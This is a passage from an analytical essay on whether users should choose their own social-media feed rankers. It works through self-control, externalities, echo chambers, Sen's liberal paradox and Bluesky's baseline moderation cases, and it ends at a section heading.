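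Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting breaks into a feed, and their model allows a rough calculation of when this helps. In the earlier case, with *p* at 0.8, the reflective self gained 1. Suppose a break has no value or pull of its own and leaves the reflective self's wish to read almost intact (with *q* at 0.99 for the break). If one item in ten is a break, the gain rises to about 1.3, because the impulsive self keeps control for less time. If one item in five is a break, the gain falls to about 0.7, because the harm from interruptions now outweighs the benefit. A reader who wants help resisting temptation therefore still has to judge how many breaks to have.

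People also need to be able to revise their choices, because they are bad at foreseeing what they want. El Malki and colleagues therefore recommend letting users adjust a feed while they read it. This would be convenient, and Bonsai's users asked for it, but people would again be choosing when their impulses are strongest.

One compromise is to make stricter settings take effect immediately and looser ones the next morning. This assumes that the strict wish is the considered one, but someone may mute a whole subject in anger and regret it an hour later. A delay on every change would treat both kinds of impulse alike, but it would also leave people stuck for a day with feeds that don't work. Some delay with a right to revise still seems better than either a permanent lock or a row of tabs, at least for people who ask for it.

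### Weighing one person's interests against each other

The equation that made free choice look ideal used a single welfare number for each person and ranker. Ana's numbers were 10 for ranker E, which favoured engagement, and 4 for ranker Q, which favoured quality. Suppose those are her numbers at eleven at night, but on reflection she would give E a 3 and Q an 8. These were Ben's numbers in the original example, so Ana's two sets of numbers conflict just as hers and Ben's did when they had to share a ranker. As before, E wins if both sets count equally, and Q wins if her reflective view counts double.

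This is an aggregation problem inside one person. Ana and Ben could avoid the one between them by using different rankers. Ana can only partly avoid her own that way, perhaps by using Q during the day and E at night, because what she reads at night affects how she sleeps and whom she follows the next day. Somebody has to decide how much her tired wishes count against her considered ones. User choice lets Ana decide this instead of a platform employee, which is a considerable improvement because she knows both sets of wishes and lives with the result. But her decision still depends partly on whoever wrote the interview questions, chose the length of the delay and, on a feed like MySky, decided where the sliders start.

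## How one person's feed affects others, and Sen's liberal paradox

The fifth premise is that a person's choice of ranker mainly affects that person. The equation that made free choice look ideal relies on this premise. If Ana's late-night feed affected only Ana, other people could leave the choice to her even when she chose badly.

An externality is an effect of one person's choice on others that the chooser doesn't bear, such as bonfire smoke that drifts into the garden next door. Reading has externalities, even though people mostly do it alone, because readers reward authors, pass on what they have read and act on it.

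### Effects on authors, targets and neighbours

| What happens when many people choose certain feeds | Who bears the effect | Can they avoid it by changing their own ranker? |
|---|---|---|
| Authors learn to write angrier posts | Other readers, and the people those posts attack | Readers mostly can; the people attacked can't |
| Attention moves from some authors to others | Authors who lose readers | No |
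| A crowd forms and harasses someone | The person under discussion | They can hide the abuse but not stop it |
| People act offline on false beliefs | Anyone who gets in the way | No |
| People have less knowledge in common | Everyone who has to decide things with them | No |

The last column matters because defenders of user choice will naturally reply that people who dislike an effect can pick another ranker. Switching helps only with harm that reaches people through their own feeds.

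Authors adapt to rankers. Spammers on Bluesky, for example, already add popular hashtags to their posts to get into custom feeds. Whether heated feeds make ordinary authors angrier is less clear. The experiments on X and Facebook couldn't detect this because they changed too few feeds for authors to notice. A platform could test it by changing the feeds of nearly everyone who reads the same authors, perhaps in a language with few speakers, and comparing what those authors wrote before and after. Hogg and colleagues hope that user choice would weaken the incentive to post clickbait, but if most readers picked heated feeds, authors would have much the same incentive as before.

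Ana's feed certainly affects authors' audiences, because time she spends on one author is time she doesn't spend on another. It is less clear whether user-chosen rankers make audiences more unequal. Quelle and Bovet found that Bluesky posts with at least one like had about two on average, while the most popular had 102,123. The default feed was chronological at the time, so great inequality evidently doesn't require an engagement-based ranker. Losing readers is also a weaker complaint than the others in the table. A baker loses money when a customer switches to another bakery, but few people think the customer owes the baker anything.

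Harassment is more serious. Suppose someone builds a feed that collects every post about a local teacher, and its readers start writing to her employer. She can pick a ranker that hides the posts from her, but her employer will still get the letters. In Quelle and Bovet's Bluesky data, accounts that had been blocked at least once had been blocked about eight times on average, and one had been blocked 18,234 times. This is some evidence of conflict, but people also block bores and spammers, and the figures don't show whether a custom feed brought any harassers together.

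False beliefs can hurt people who never saw the posts. In December 2016 a man fired a rifle inside a Washington pizzeria because he believed a false story, which had spread online, that abused children were being held there. The staff had no control over which feeds carried the story. This case shows that such harm is possible, but not how common it is or how much a different ranker would have helped. On Bluesky, only 0.14% of posts with links pointed to sources that Quelle and Bovet associate with conspiracy theories, propaganda or fake news. The low share probably has more to do with who joined than with the feeds, and it excludes false claims posted without links.

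The evidence is weakest for the loss of shared knowledge. Ben loses almost nothing if Ana swaps local news for triathlon posts, but if most of the town does the same, he may find himself arguing about a new bypass with neighbours who have never heard of it. The Add News ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge didn't improve people's knowledge of the news, so feeds may matter less to common knowledge than critics fear. However, participants still saw their ordinary feeds on their phones.

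### Echo chambers

Fukuyama conceded that middleware would reinforce echo chambers, where people mostly encounter views like their own. Critics often treat this as the main externality of user choice.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* and find it mixed. In one study of Facebook, people's own choices did more than the ranker to reduce their contact with opposing views. In another, political separation grew at every step from what the algorithm offered to what users engaged with. If people's own choices already account for much of the separation, letting them choose the ranker as well could increase it. The feeds that Milli and colleagues built from Twitter users' stated preferences did contain less content from the other political side.

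The amount of harm a one-sided feed does is also uncertain. D'Ignazi and colleagues cite an experiment in which exposure to opposing views increased partisan hostility. They also cite the 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which had little short-term effect on attitudes. The later experiment on X did change people's feelings toward the other party, but it varied how much hostility they saw rather than balancing the two sides. So anyone who wants to limit choice to make feeds less one-sided has to explain why more exposure to opposing views would help.

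A whole network can lean one way politically without custom feeds causing it. Quelle and Bovet found that Bluesky's users shared mostly left-of-centre news sources, and that very few leaned right. These users had sorted themselves by deciding which network to join. Yet on Israel and Palestine they split into two distinct clusters, with the pro-Palestinian side larger and gaining.

### When people share a recommender

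One reader's clicks can change other people's feeds even if no author writes anything differently, because many rankers learn from everyone who uses them. For example, Bluesky's For You feed shows each reader posts that people with similar likes have liked.

D'Ignazi and colleagues tested the effect on 1,534 people in the United States. On each of four controversial topics, participants saw a list of ten articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum. They picked one to read and could then say that they would like or share it. Their responses moved articles up the list for later participants. Some participants saw a single neutral list, where only clicks counted. Others saw a partisan list, with separate versions for the left, centre and right, where a like or share added as much popularity as 100 extra clicks.

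On the partisan lists, clicks on the most extreme articles from a participant's own side rose by about 20%, mostly replacing clicks on centrist articles. In the version for the right, far-right articles climbed from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2, while centrist ones fell from 2.4 to 5.5.

This happened because people with extreme views liked or shared about half of what they opened, compared with 30–40% for everyone else, which gave them more influence over the list. Milder participants on the same side then saw those articles nearer the top. Each step up the list made an article about 9% more likely to get a click, which compounds over nine steps to make the top article more than twice as likely to get one as the tenth.

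The experiment measured clicks rather than changes in belief, and its bonus of 100 clicks was extreme. It also separated the lists and rewarded likes at the same time, and in simulations the separation increased polarisation more. This matters for middleware because people on one side of politics who all chose the same ranker would in effect have a separate list, and the most partisan of them could shape what the more moderate ones read. A moderate reader could switch rankers, but only after noticing this influence.

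People can also use this influence to help each other. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with something, or avoided doing so, to change other people's feeds. Readers on TikTok have organised campaigns to boost marginalised authors they believe the algorithm suppresses.

Such a campaign can work because a recommender with limited data keeps the strongest patterns in people's ratings and discards the rest. Suppose six readers each give a popular novel a rating of 1, two others each give an obscure novel a 1, and nobody rates anything else. A standard measure of a pattern's strength is its singular value, which here is the square root of the number of readers, or 2.45 for the popular novel and 1.41 for the obscure one. If the recommender discards patterns with singular values below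 1.5, it keeps no information about what the two readers like.

Suppose three fans of the popular novel also give the obscure one a rating of 0.9. The weaker pattern rises to 1.55, so the recommender keeps it, and all eight readers get the book they like best. If the three had rated it above 1, the recommender would have mistaken them for fans of the obscure novel. Fedorova and colleagues prove a general version of this result and give conditions under which a campaign improves recommendations for some people without making them worse for anyone. In their simulations with data from the book site Goodreads, campaigns significantly improved recommendations for readers of niche books, with very little loss of accuracy overall. But the simulated campaign enlisted 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books, far more than a real campaign could expect.

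If the six readers and the two used different rankers, neither group would affect the other. The two would no longer need anyone's help, but their ranker would learn from only two people. Separate rankers therefore remove some harmful externalities and some useful ones.

### Three people and a heated feed

Free choice can leave everyone worse off even if each person chooses sensibly. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara can each use a calm feed or a heated one full of quarrels. The heated feed raises its user's welfare by 2 units and lowers that of each of the other two by 1.5, perhaps because its user picks fights with them. The calm feed doesn't change anyone's welfare.

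| How many of the others use the heated feed | Ana's welfare if she uses it too | Ana's welfare if she uses the calm feed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| One | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Both | −1 | −3 |

Ana is 2 better off with the heated feed, whatever the others do. The same is true of Ben and Cara, so all three choose it, and each ends up with 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1. If none of them chose it, each would have 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a worse result for all of them.

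With *n* people, a benefit *b* to the user and a cost *c* to each other person, everyone ends up with

b − (n − 1) × c

Among three people, each person's benefit of 2 becomes a net loss if *c* is above 1. If *c* were 0.8, each would end up with 0.4, and free choice would beat a ban even though everyone would still suffer some harm from the others. On a network of a million people, harm of just over two millionths to each other person would cancel the benefit.

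The fifth premise could therefore be true of any single choice, in the sense that no other person notices it, and still be false of everyone's choices together. This argument is easy to abuse, because a critic could condemn almost any feed by claiming that it does a harm of two millionths, which nobody can measure. Tiny benefits to others also add up. The numbers in the game are invented, and real heated feeds may or may not do enough combined harm to make the premise false. The experiments on polarisation don't settle this, since they measured how readers felt about their opponents, not what the opponents suffered as a result.

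### Sen's theorem with one post

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen found a conflict that arises even when nobody harms anyone. He began with matters that ought to be nobody else's business. In his example, if you prefer pink walls to white, society should let you have them, even if most of the community would rather your walls were white.

What someone reads seems a good example of such a matter. Suppose a post contains a crude joke, and there are three possible outcomes: nobody sees it, only Ana sees it, or only Ben sees it. Ana finds the joke disgusting and would prefer that nobody saw it, but she would rather see it herself than have Ben see it, because he would enjoy it. Ben would like to see the joke, but he would be even happier if Ana had to see it instead.

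| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Nobody sees it | Ana sees it | Ben sees it |
| Ben | Ana sees it | Ben sees it | Nobody sees it |

Suppose we want one ranking of the outcomes for the two of them, and let each be decisive about their own exposure:

1. "Nobody sees it" and "Ana sees it" differ only in what Ana reads. She prefers "nobody", so that ranks above "Ana".
2. "Nobody sees it" and "Ben sees it" differ only in what Ben reads. He prefers to see it, so "Ben" ranks above "nobody".
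3. Both of them prefer "Ana sees it" to "Ben sees it", so the Pareto condition puts "Ana" above "Ben".

The ranking runs in a circle. "Nobody" beats "Ana", "Ana" beats "Ben", and "Ben" beats "nobody", so there is no best outcome.

Sen proved that this problem is unavoidable. If a rule meets the Pareto condition and makes at least two people decisive over one pair of options each, there is some set of individual rankings for which it can't find a best option. Geist (2009), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, a lecture named after Sen's paper, divides the proof into three cases. Since the rule has to work for every set of rankings, one set for which it fails is enough to prove each case.

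- *The two people are decisive over the same pair.* If they disagree about it, each option has to rank above the other, which is impossible.
- *Their pairs have one option in common.* The joke is an example, with "nobody sees it" as the common option. The same rankings cause a circle whatever the three options are.
- *Their pairs have nothing in common.* Let one person be decisive over *x* and *y*, and the other over *z* and *w*. The first person ranks the options *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, and the second ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Their rights put *x* above *y* and *z* above *w*. Both prefer *y* to *z* and *w* to *x*, so the ranking again runs in a circle.

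If there are more people, give all of them the first person's ranking, so that the unanimous preferences stay unanimous. This completes the proof.

A weighted score would avoid the circle by comparing how strongly Ana and Ben feel. But it would override one person's right whenever the other felt strongly enough.

When people choose their own rankers, nobody has to compute a joint ranking. Ana's ranker hides the joke and Ben's shows it, so only Ben sees it. Adding the possibility that both see it doesn't change this, as long as Ana would still rather not see it and Ben still would. Feeds can therefore work despite the paradox, but a network can't let people choose what they see and also guarantee that there is no other outcome everyone would prefer.

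Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' answers. Mishra concludes that such training, if democratic, can't respect every user's private preferences, and recommends models for particular groups, much as middleware offers different rankers. The theorem applies if several people are decisive over a model's answers, but Mishra's example doesn't illustrate it. Two people rank three statements about a political party, one in the order 3, 1, 2 and the other in the order 2, 3, 1. The rights Mishra gives them put 2 above 3 and 3 above 1, which is a consistent order. It is also unclear whether the answers of a model that everybody shares are a private matter.

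### Real costs and mere disapproval

In Sen's paradox, as in the three-person game, people use their freedom and reach an outcome that all of them like less than another. In *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, Saari and Petron (2019) credit Fine (1975) with identifying Sen's own example as a prisoner's dilemma.

We can tell the two problems apart by imagining that people stopped caring what others read. Ben would still lose 1.5 from Ana's heated feed, because its users would still pick fights with him. But Ana would no longer lose anything if Ben saw the joke.

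Saari and Petron's definition of externality covers both cases. They say a decision causes a "strong negative externality" if someone else prefers the opposite and ranks at least one other option in between. They prove that in every circle of the kind Sen described, each person suffers at least one such externality. This is true of the joke, because Ben ranks "Ana sees it" two places above "nobody sees it", and Ana ranks "nobody sees it" two places above "Ben sees it".

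They also explain that the circle arises because giving people rights makes a rule ignore some of their preferences, such as what Ben thinks about Ana's exposure. The preferences the rule still uses would be the same if Ana and Ben both had the circular preference "nobody" over "Ana" over "Ben" over "nobody", so the rule's result can't depend on whether their actual preferences are consistent or circular.

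Saari and Petron's remedy is to let people decide a matter only if their choice doesn't cause anyone a strong negative externality, which they prove prevents circles. In the joke example, this would take away both people's right to decide. Ana couldn't refuse the joke, because Ben strongly objects to her not seeing it, and he couldn't insist on seeing it, because she strongly objects to that. A rule could then put the joke in Ana's feed because Ben enjoys her discomfort. The remedy makes more sense when the objectors have actually lost something, as in the heated feed or one of Saari and Petron's own examples, laws against loud music in public that the authorities enforce only when someone complains.

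### Waiving and trading rights

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed that people's rights should lapse when using them would backfire. *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (Karni 1976) sets out the condition. Ana loses her right to avoid an outcome if other people's rights and unanimous preferences would then lead to something she likes no better than that outcome. If she hides the joke, Ben will see it, which she likes even less than seeing it herself. Her right therefore lapses, "Ana sees it" wins, and the circle disappears.

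It would be strange for a feed to show Ana a joke she asked not to see because the software inferred that she would rather see it herself than let Ben enjoy it. The software would also need data on her preferences about Ben's feed and the ability to keep the joke from him.

Karni proves, with an example about marriage, that people can manipulate Gibbard's rule by misreporting their preferences. This also works in the joke example. Suppose Ben doesn't want to see the joke but wants Ana to, so his true ranking is "Ana", "nobody", "Ben". If he reports this honestly, Ana keeps her right and nobody sees the joke. If he pretends he wants to see it, her right lapses and the joke appears in her feed. Ana can respond by pretending she would rather Ben saw it than see it herself. Ben then gets the joke, which he didn't want, unless he stops pretending.

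Ana and Ben could reach the same outcome by contract if she agreed to read the joke and he agreed not to, which would at least require her consent. But once they had agreed, Ana would be better off scrolling past the joke and Ben reading it, so each would have to monitor what the other read.

A contract makes more sense for the three-person game, but all three people have to sign it. If only Ana and Ben switch to the calm feed, each gets −1.5, which is worse than the −1 they get when nobody switches, while Cara gets 2. This gives Cara a reason to refuse to sign, and on a network of millions somebody surely would refuse.

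Saari and Petron suggest "tit for tat", in which people cooperate as long as others do and retaliate when they don't. This can work between people who deal with each other repeatedly and care enough about the future. But it requires knowing who has cheated, and on Bluesky, for example, people can't see which feeds others have pinned.

### Rights as limits on the options

The philosopher Robert Nozick answered Sen by arguing that people's rights remove options and society then chooses among the rest, so rights don't belong in the group's ranking. Ana rules out seeing the joke herself, which leaves "nobody" and "Ben". Ben rules out "nobody". Only "Ben" remains, so there is nothing to rank and no circle. This describes fairly well what happens when people choose their own rankers. Both would still prefer that Ana had seen the joke instead of Ben, but Nozick's view allows rights to lead to an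 outcome that both like less.

Other writers describe rights as game forms. A game form lists what each person may do and what follows from each combination of actions, without mentioning anyone's preferences. Ana has a right to choose her feed if she may pick any ranker and nobody may stop her, whatever the outcome. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argue that this account often fits our ordinary idea of a right better than Sen's definition does.

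Their counterexample, which Geist summarises, adapts well to feeds. Suppose Ana and Ben must each choose news or sport without knowing the other's choice. Ana wants them to read the same thing so they can discuss it, while Ben wants them to read different things.

| Ana's feed | Ben's feed | Ana's ranking | Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | News | 1st | 3rd |
| Sport | Sport | 2nd | 4th |
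| Sport | News | 3rd | 1st |
| News | Sport | 4th | 2nd |

If both are cautious and avoid the choice that could lead to their worst outcome, Ana picks sport and Ben picks news. Ana would have preferred news for both, which differs from the actual outcome only in her own feed. If she were decisive over these two outcomes in Sen's sense, the actual outcome would violate her right, even though she chose her feed freely. Sen's definition seems to demand too much, because it guarantees people a result when they may only want a free choice.

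Game forms don't remove the conflict with the Pareto condition. Gaertner and colleagues themselves wrote, as quoted by Saari and Petron, that the conflict persists "under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights" they could think of. According to Zamora Bonilla, Chung proved in 2019 that it can also return under more sophisticated assumptions.

Sen objected that game forms are inflexible because they don't allow trade-offs between rights violations. *Rights* (Sugden, 1993) replies that there are good reasons to refuse such trade-offs if rights rest on a contract between people. On a network, a strict game form wouldn't let moderators block one person's feed to protect ten others from a crowd, unless its rules had allowed this from the start. The initial rules therefore matter a great deal, including the rule on whether an operator may collect strangers' posts.

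*Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) argues that if the writers of a constitution choose well which actions to protect, paradoxes like Sen's will be unlikely and do little harm. Choosing a feed is probably a good action to protect by this standard, because few people would read something they hate just to keep a stranger from enjoying it.

### Whose preferences count

Sen himself suggested not counting some preferences. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, makes this precise by defining a "liberal" as someone who wants their preferences to count only where they are compatible with what other people want in their own private matters.

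For her own feed, Ana ranks "nobody" above "Ana", and for his, Ben ranks "Ben" above "nobody". Together these preferences give the order "Ben", "nobody", "Ana". If Ana is a liberal, she still asks others to count her preference for "nobody" over "Ana", but not her preference for "Ana" over "Ben". The Pareto condition requires unanimity, so it no longer applies to that pair, and "Ben" becomes the best outcome. One liberal is enough to remove the conflict, even if everyone else is meddlesome.

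This seems the best reply for feeds. It gives the same outcome as free choice and explains why nobody should mind that Ana and Ben both prefer a different outcome. Sen's theorem is therefore a less serious objection to user choice than the three-person game, because a network can reasonably ignore Ana's opinion of Ben's taste in jokes, but a heated feed does harm even if the network ignores it.

Meddling can be hard to tell from legitimate concern. Geist points out that a prude may object to someone else's reading because of how that person might behave afterwards. Suppose the post contains Ana's home address instead of a joke, and Ben has threatened her. She still ranks "nobody" first, "Ana" second and "Ben" last, but discounting her preference about what Ben sees would now clearly be wrong. A rule based only on rankings would treat the two posts alike. Somebody has to consider what Ben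 could do with the address and decide whether he may see it, whichever ranker he has chosen.

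## Rules that apply whichever ranker a user chooses

A rule that keeps Ana's home address from Ben works only if it overrides his ranker. That makes it a baseline constraint, a rule that applies to everyone whichever ranker they choose. The sixth premise is that little has to be decided for everyone, so its defenders can accept a few baseline constraints but not a long list of disputed ones.

### Grounds for overriding a user's choice

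The four main reasons not to leave a matter to users are harm to people who had no part in the choice, illegality, the protection of children, and the security of the system everyone shares. Each covers some clear cases and some disputed ones.

Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest case, and hardly anyone would want users to be able to opt out of their removal. The child is harmed again each time someone shares them, and a user who filters them out does not prevent that. Bluesky (2026) describes comparing uploads with a database of digital fingerprints of known images and removing matches before users or moderators see them. In 2025 the system diverted 12,647 items, and after specialists reviewed them, the company sent 5,238 reports to the US centre that collects such cases.

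Other rules that protect children are much more contested. A Mississippi age-verification law took effect in August 2025, before Bluesky had a system that could comply, so the company blocked everyone in the state, including adults. Adults who verified their age could return in December.

Doxxing means publishing private information about someone, such as a home address, without their consent. The victim can't escape the danger by choosing another ranker, so the case for a baseline rule is strong. But publishing an address is often lawful in the United States, and whether it does harm depends on context. For example, a chef who lives above her restaurant would have little reason to object to a review that gives its address, but she would have good reason to object if the address appeared in a thread about how to frighten her.

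Lawful but hateful speech is harder, because readers can filter it out for themselves but can't stop it from influencing others. Bluesky leaves part of the decision to users. Its moderators labelled posts or accounts "intolerant" about 60,000 times in 2025, and according to EFF, users can choose to see such content, hide it or get a warning first. But the company itself decided what to remove under its rules on respectful discourse, which cover serious harassment and threats, and it took down about 32,000 items.

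Spam threatens the shared system only in large quantities. *AT Moderation Architecture*, by Bluesky engineer Bryan Newbold, describes responses that get stricter as spam increases. A little unwanted advertising gets a label, more gets an account suspended, and other servers can refuse to connect to a server that exists to flood the network. But people disagree about what counts as spam, too. Gizmodo's *Bluesky Is Clearly Not a Johnny Cash Fan* mentions criticism of Bluesky for banning Palestinians who were trying to raise money. Someone who sends the same appeal to hundreds of strangers can look like a spammer even if they really need the help.

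### Who can avoid which layer

On Bluesky, a post passes through several services before anyone reads it. A host stores the author's account, a relay collects posts from all the hosts, a large server called an AppView prepares them for display, and an app shows them. A labeler can tag posts or accounts so that apps hide them or warn about them. The Bluesky company runs its own version of each service, and others may run theirs.

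| Layer | Can a user of Bluesky's app avoid it? | Can another app avoid it? | Can another host avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by Bluesky's host | No | No, unless it has a copy | Yes, for accounts it stores |
| Removal by Bluesky's AppView | No | Only by using a different AppView | No |
| Bluesky's own labeler | Only its optional labels | Yes | No |
| Labelers the user has added | Yes | Yes | Not involved |
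| The user's settings | Yes | Yes | Not involved |

Bluesky (2024) illustrates the optional labelers with an imaginary "Spider Shield" that hides pictures of spiders from people who subscribe to it. Balduf, Tyson and colleagues (2024), in *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky*, counted 62 labelers about two months after the company let anyone run one, but only 36 had issued a label. By then, outsiders were issuing most of the labels.

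These services can only add to the company's moderation. A user can turn off Bluesky's "rude" label but not its labeler, which can also make the app hide a post completely. The only way to avoid this is to use another app. *Aligning Profit and People*, a draft blog post from late 2025, estimates that 99% of people who use a Bluesky app use the company's own, so rules that are optional for the network apply to nearly everyone on it. Newbold acknowledges that avoiding a rule takes social as well as technical effort, since someone has to persuade a community to move.

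### Accounts hidden in Turkey

In March 2025 Turkish police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and a leading opposition politician. Protests followed, the government ordered X to block accounts, and some users moved to Bluesky. *Bluesky, censorship and country-based moderation* (Hof, 2025) reports that Turkish courts had ordered the blocking of 44 Bluesky accounts by 5 April, and that Bluesky hid 18 accounts and two posts from people in Turkey between 14 and 17 April. Bluesky did this with a labeler for Turkey, which its app applies automatically to anyone who connects from there.

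Some reports said that access to 72 Bluesky accounts was restricted in Turkey. According to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Bluesky restricts access to 72 accounts in Turkey amid government pressure*, internet providers had blocked 59 of these under court orders, and Bluesky had hidden the other 13.

Turkish courts ruled against the accounts, and Bluesky decided to comply. Readers in Turkey had no vote in either decision. Bluesky's head of trust and safety, Aaron Rodericks, had said in 2024 that the company might restrict content in a country after a valid legal request. Hof takes this to mean that staff check whether an order is legally valid, not whether it is just.

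The case shows why illegality is a poor test of what people agree on. According to OSW's *Discipline and punish*, the same Turkish law allows blocking for child sexual exploitation, for insulting Atatürk, the founder of the republic, and for any threat to public security.

Bluesky still had a reason to comply, because the government might otherwise have blocked the whole app. A reader who mainly wanted news of the protests might have preferred to take that risk, while someone who used Bluesky to talk about football probably wouldn't have. The company had to choose one policy for both, and no choice of ranker could have given each what they wanted.

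People in Turkey could still see the hidden accounts through most other apps, which ignored the country labelers. Anyone could look up which accounts Bluesky had hidden, because the labels were public. But access through other apps may last only while few people use them. Several developers told TechCrunch that they wouldn't worry about country labelers until Apple threatened to remove their apps from its store, according to a passage quoted in *Government censorship comes to Bluesky, but not its third-party apps...yet*.

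### Quarrels over bans

In December 2024 thousands of users demanded that Bluesky ban Jesse Singal, a journalist whose writing on trans issues they considered harmful. According to MediaPost's *Bluesky's Safe-Space Reputation Threatened By One User's Views On Trans Issues*, the company banned him, reinstated him and then let users opt out of seeing his posts. A defender of user choice would probably have recommended that last step. The critics still wanted him banned, and hiding his posts from themselves didn't stop everyone else from seeing what he wrote about trans people.

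Users later had a similar argument about ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. A critic quoted in *On ICE, Verification, and Presence As Harm* argued that the agency's presence intimidated people, whatever it posted. *Trump Administration's Arrival on Bluesky Highlights Growing Pains for Open Networks* traces such disputes to a disagreement about what evidence should count. Bluesky judges accounts by what they do on the network, while many users want it to consider what the account holders do elsewhere. The two sides disagree about whether presence alone is a harm or merely something people disapprove of.

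Other users think the rules are already too strict. The petition *Bluesky, stop censoring your users! Fix your policy!* complained that the October 2025 guidelines would unfairly punish artists, sex workers and makers of adult games, among others. No single set of rules could satisfy both these petitioners and Singal's critics.

People can also agree on a rule and disagree about how to apply it. In November 2025 Bluesky suspended the writer Sarah Kendzior for posting that she wanted to shoot the author of an article "just to watch him die". The article was about Johnny Cash, and she was adapting one of his best-known lyrics. According to Gizmodo, the company cited its ban on threatening or wishing harm to others. The Bluesky engineer Paul Frazee defended strict enforcement, arguing that everybody would otherwise claim to be joking. That argument is reasonable for a large public network, but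 strict enforcement also punishes some harmless jokes to make real threats easier to stop. Bluesky writes and enforces this rule, and it also hears the appeals.

Rodericks defends relying on written rules in *Moderating With Humans, For Humans*. He recalls a user who wanted an account suspended for bearing false witness, in violation of the Ten Commandments. The report failed because Bluesky's guidelines don't include that commandment. Written rules limit what moderators can do, but someone first has to decide what to include.

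### Blacksky

The technologist Rudy Fraser founded Blacksky, which began as a feed for Black users and grew into the best-known attempt to build an alternative to the company's services. According to Blacksky's *List of our services*, it now has its own host, relay, labeler and web app, and a site where members help write its guidelines.

Running a separate host was not enough to make Blacksky independent of Bluesky's moderation. In October 2025 Bluesky banned a user called Link, whose account Blacksky hosted, over a post that the company interpreted as a threat. His posts also disappeared from Blacksky, which still relied on Bluesky's AppView at the time. A month later, Kendzior's posts remained visible on Blacksky during her suspension, although Bluesky hosted them.

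By February 2026, Blacksky's web app copied Bluesky's bans automatically, according to the app's guide. People whose accounts Blacksky hosts can ask for a review, and they get their access back if they haven't broken Blacksky's own terms, though they still can't use Bluesky's private messages. Bluesky's bans therefore apply by default even on Blacksky.

Blacksky also asks its members how to moderate. In early 2026 it planned posts that only members could see, so Bluesky's moderators wouldn't have access to them. *Moderation on Blacksky-Only Posts* invited members to vote on whether to use machine learning, volunteer peer moderators or both. Machine learning would spare people from looking at disturbing images, while volunteers would give the community more control. Blacksky estimated that it would need ten to fifteen volunteers for about 100,000 images and videos a month.

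This procedure is more democratic than Bluesky's, but the result binds everyone who uses the app. Members who prefer human moderators have to accept software if the others vote for it. As on a Mastodon server, aggregation still happens, but in a smaller group.

### The case for a thin baseline

The argument against the sixth premise is that setting baseline rules is itself aggregation. Some rules have to bind everyone, people disagree about what those rules should be, and whoever sets them must decide whose preferences prevail.

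The best reply is that this matters little if the baseline contains only rules that override almost nobody's considered wishes, such as a ban on child abuse images. People would then have much less to fight over and could settle the rest by choosing their own rankers and labelers.

Keller, Husovec and Knodel (2025) propose in *Bluesky Community Guidelines Input* that Bluesky maintain a collection of "presumptively legal" posts that other apps could build on. It would leave out known child abuse images and posts that a credible legal notice had identified as unlawful, but keep posts that only broke a company's guidelines. Small developers could then offer their own moderation without each processing the same legal demands. Keller and colleagues cite the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent as a warning of the legal trouble that follows when every participant has to handle such demands alone.

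They acknowledge that spam and differences between national laws would complicate the task. A more basic problem is that such a collection could contain Ana's address, since publishing it may be legal. Each app would then have to decide whether to remove it, and she would be in danger if even one popular app left it up.

Leaving a rule out of the baseline isn't always neutral. Suppose 70 of 100 people want a rule against posting home addresses, and 55 want a rule against crude jokes. Without a rule on jokes, the 55 can hide them and the other 45 can still read them, so both groups get most of what they want. Without a rule on addresses, the 70 can hide such posts from their own feeds, but others can still post and read their addresses. Omitting that rule therefore constrains the 70, just as adopting it would constrain the other 30.

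A thin baseline therefore reduces conflict only where people can protect themselves by filtering. Where they can't, keeping the baseline thin favors those who want to post. That choice is made for everyone, though it may be the right one, for instance to protect political speech.

### Whether the baseline stays thin

The share of enforcement that users can switch off and the share that people with different politics would agree with are better evidence of a thin baseline than a short list of rules, since a single vague rule can cover almost anything. To measure agreement, a researcher could show a random sample of removed posts to people from opposed groups and ask whether each post should have stayed up. If most people in every group agreed with nearly all the removals, the baseline would count as thin.

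Bluesky's own figures give some support to the premise. The platform applied 5.5 million labels in 2024 and three times as many, 16.5 million, in 2025, while account removals only doubled. Adult content received 14.2 million labels but led to fewer than 2,000 removals. Only about 1.3% of all removals were made under the rules on respectful discourse, and most of the others concerned spam, impersonation and similar abuse. Users also do a great deal of moderation themselves. A study summarised by Queen Mary University of London (2026) found that blocking by the community affects the visibility of more than 90% of Bluesky's content.

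Other figures point the opposite way. Account removals grew faster than the number of users, from about 4% of year-end users to about 5%, although a rise in spam could explain this. Legal requests rose from 238 to 1,470. Only 196 of the 1,470 were for content removal, and Bluesky considered 132 of those valid, but one order can matter a lot if it concerns an opposition politician.

The company has also started to shape conversations that break no law. In October 2025 it began testing a system that makes replies less visible in its app if it classifies them as toxic, spammy, off-topic or posted in bad faith. Readers can still open them with an extra click, and replies from accounts they follow stay visible. Daily reports of antisocial behaviour fell by about 79%. This is a large benefit if it means people had better conversations, but people also can't report replies they don't see. Demoting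 off-topic replies goes much further than removing child abuse images, and one would expect a baseline to grow this way, through small improvements that most users welcome.

### Who could set the rules

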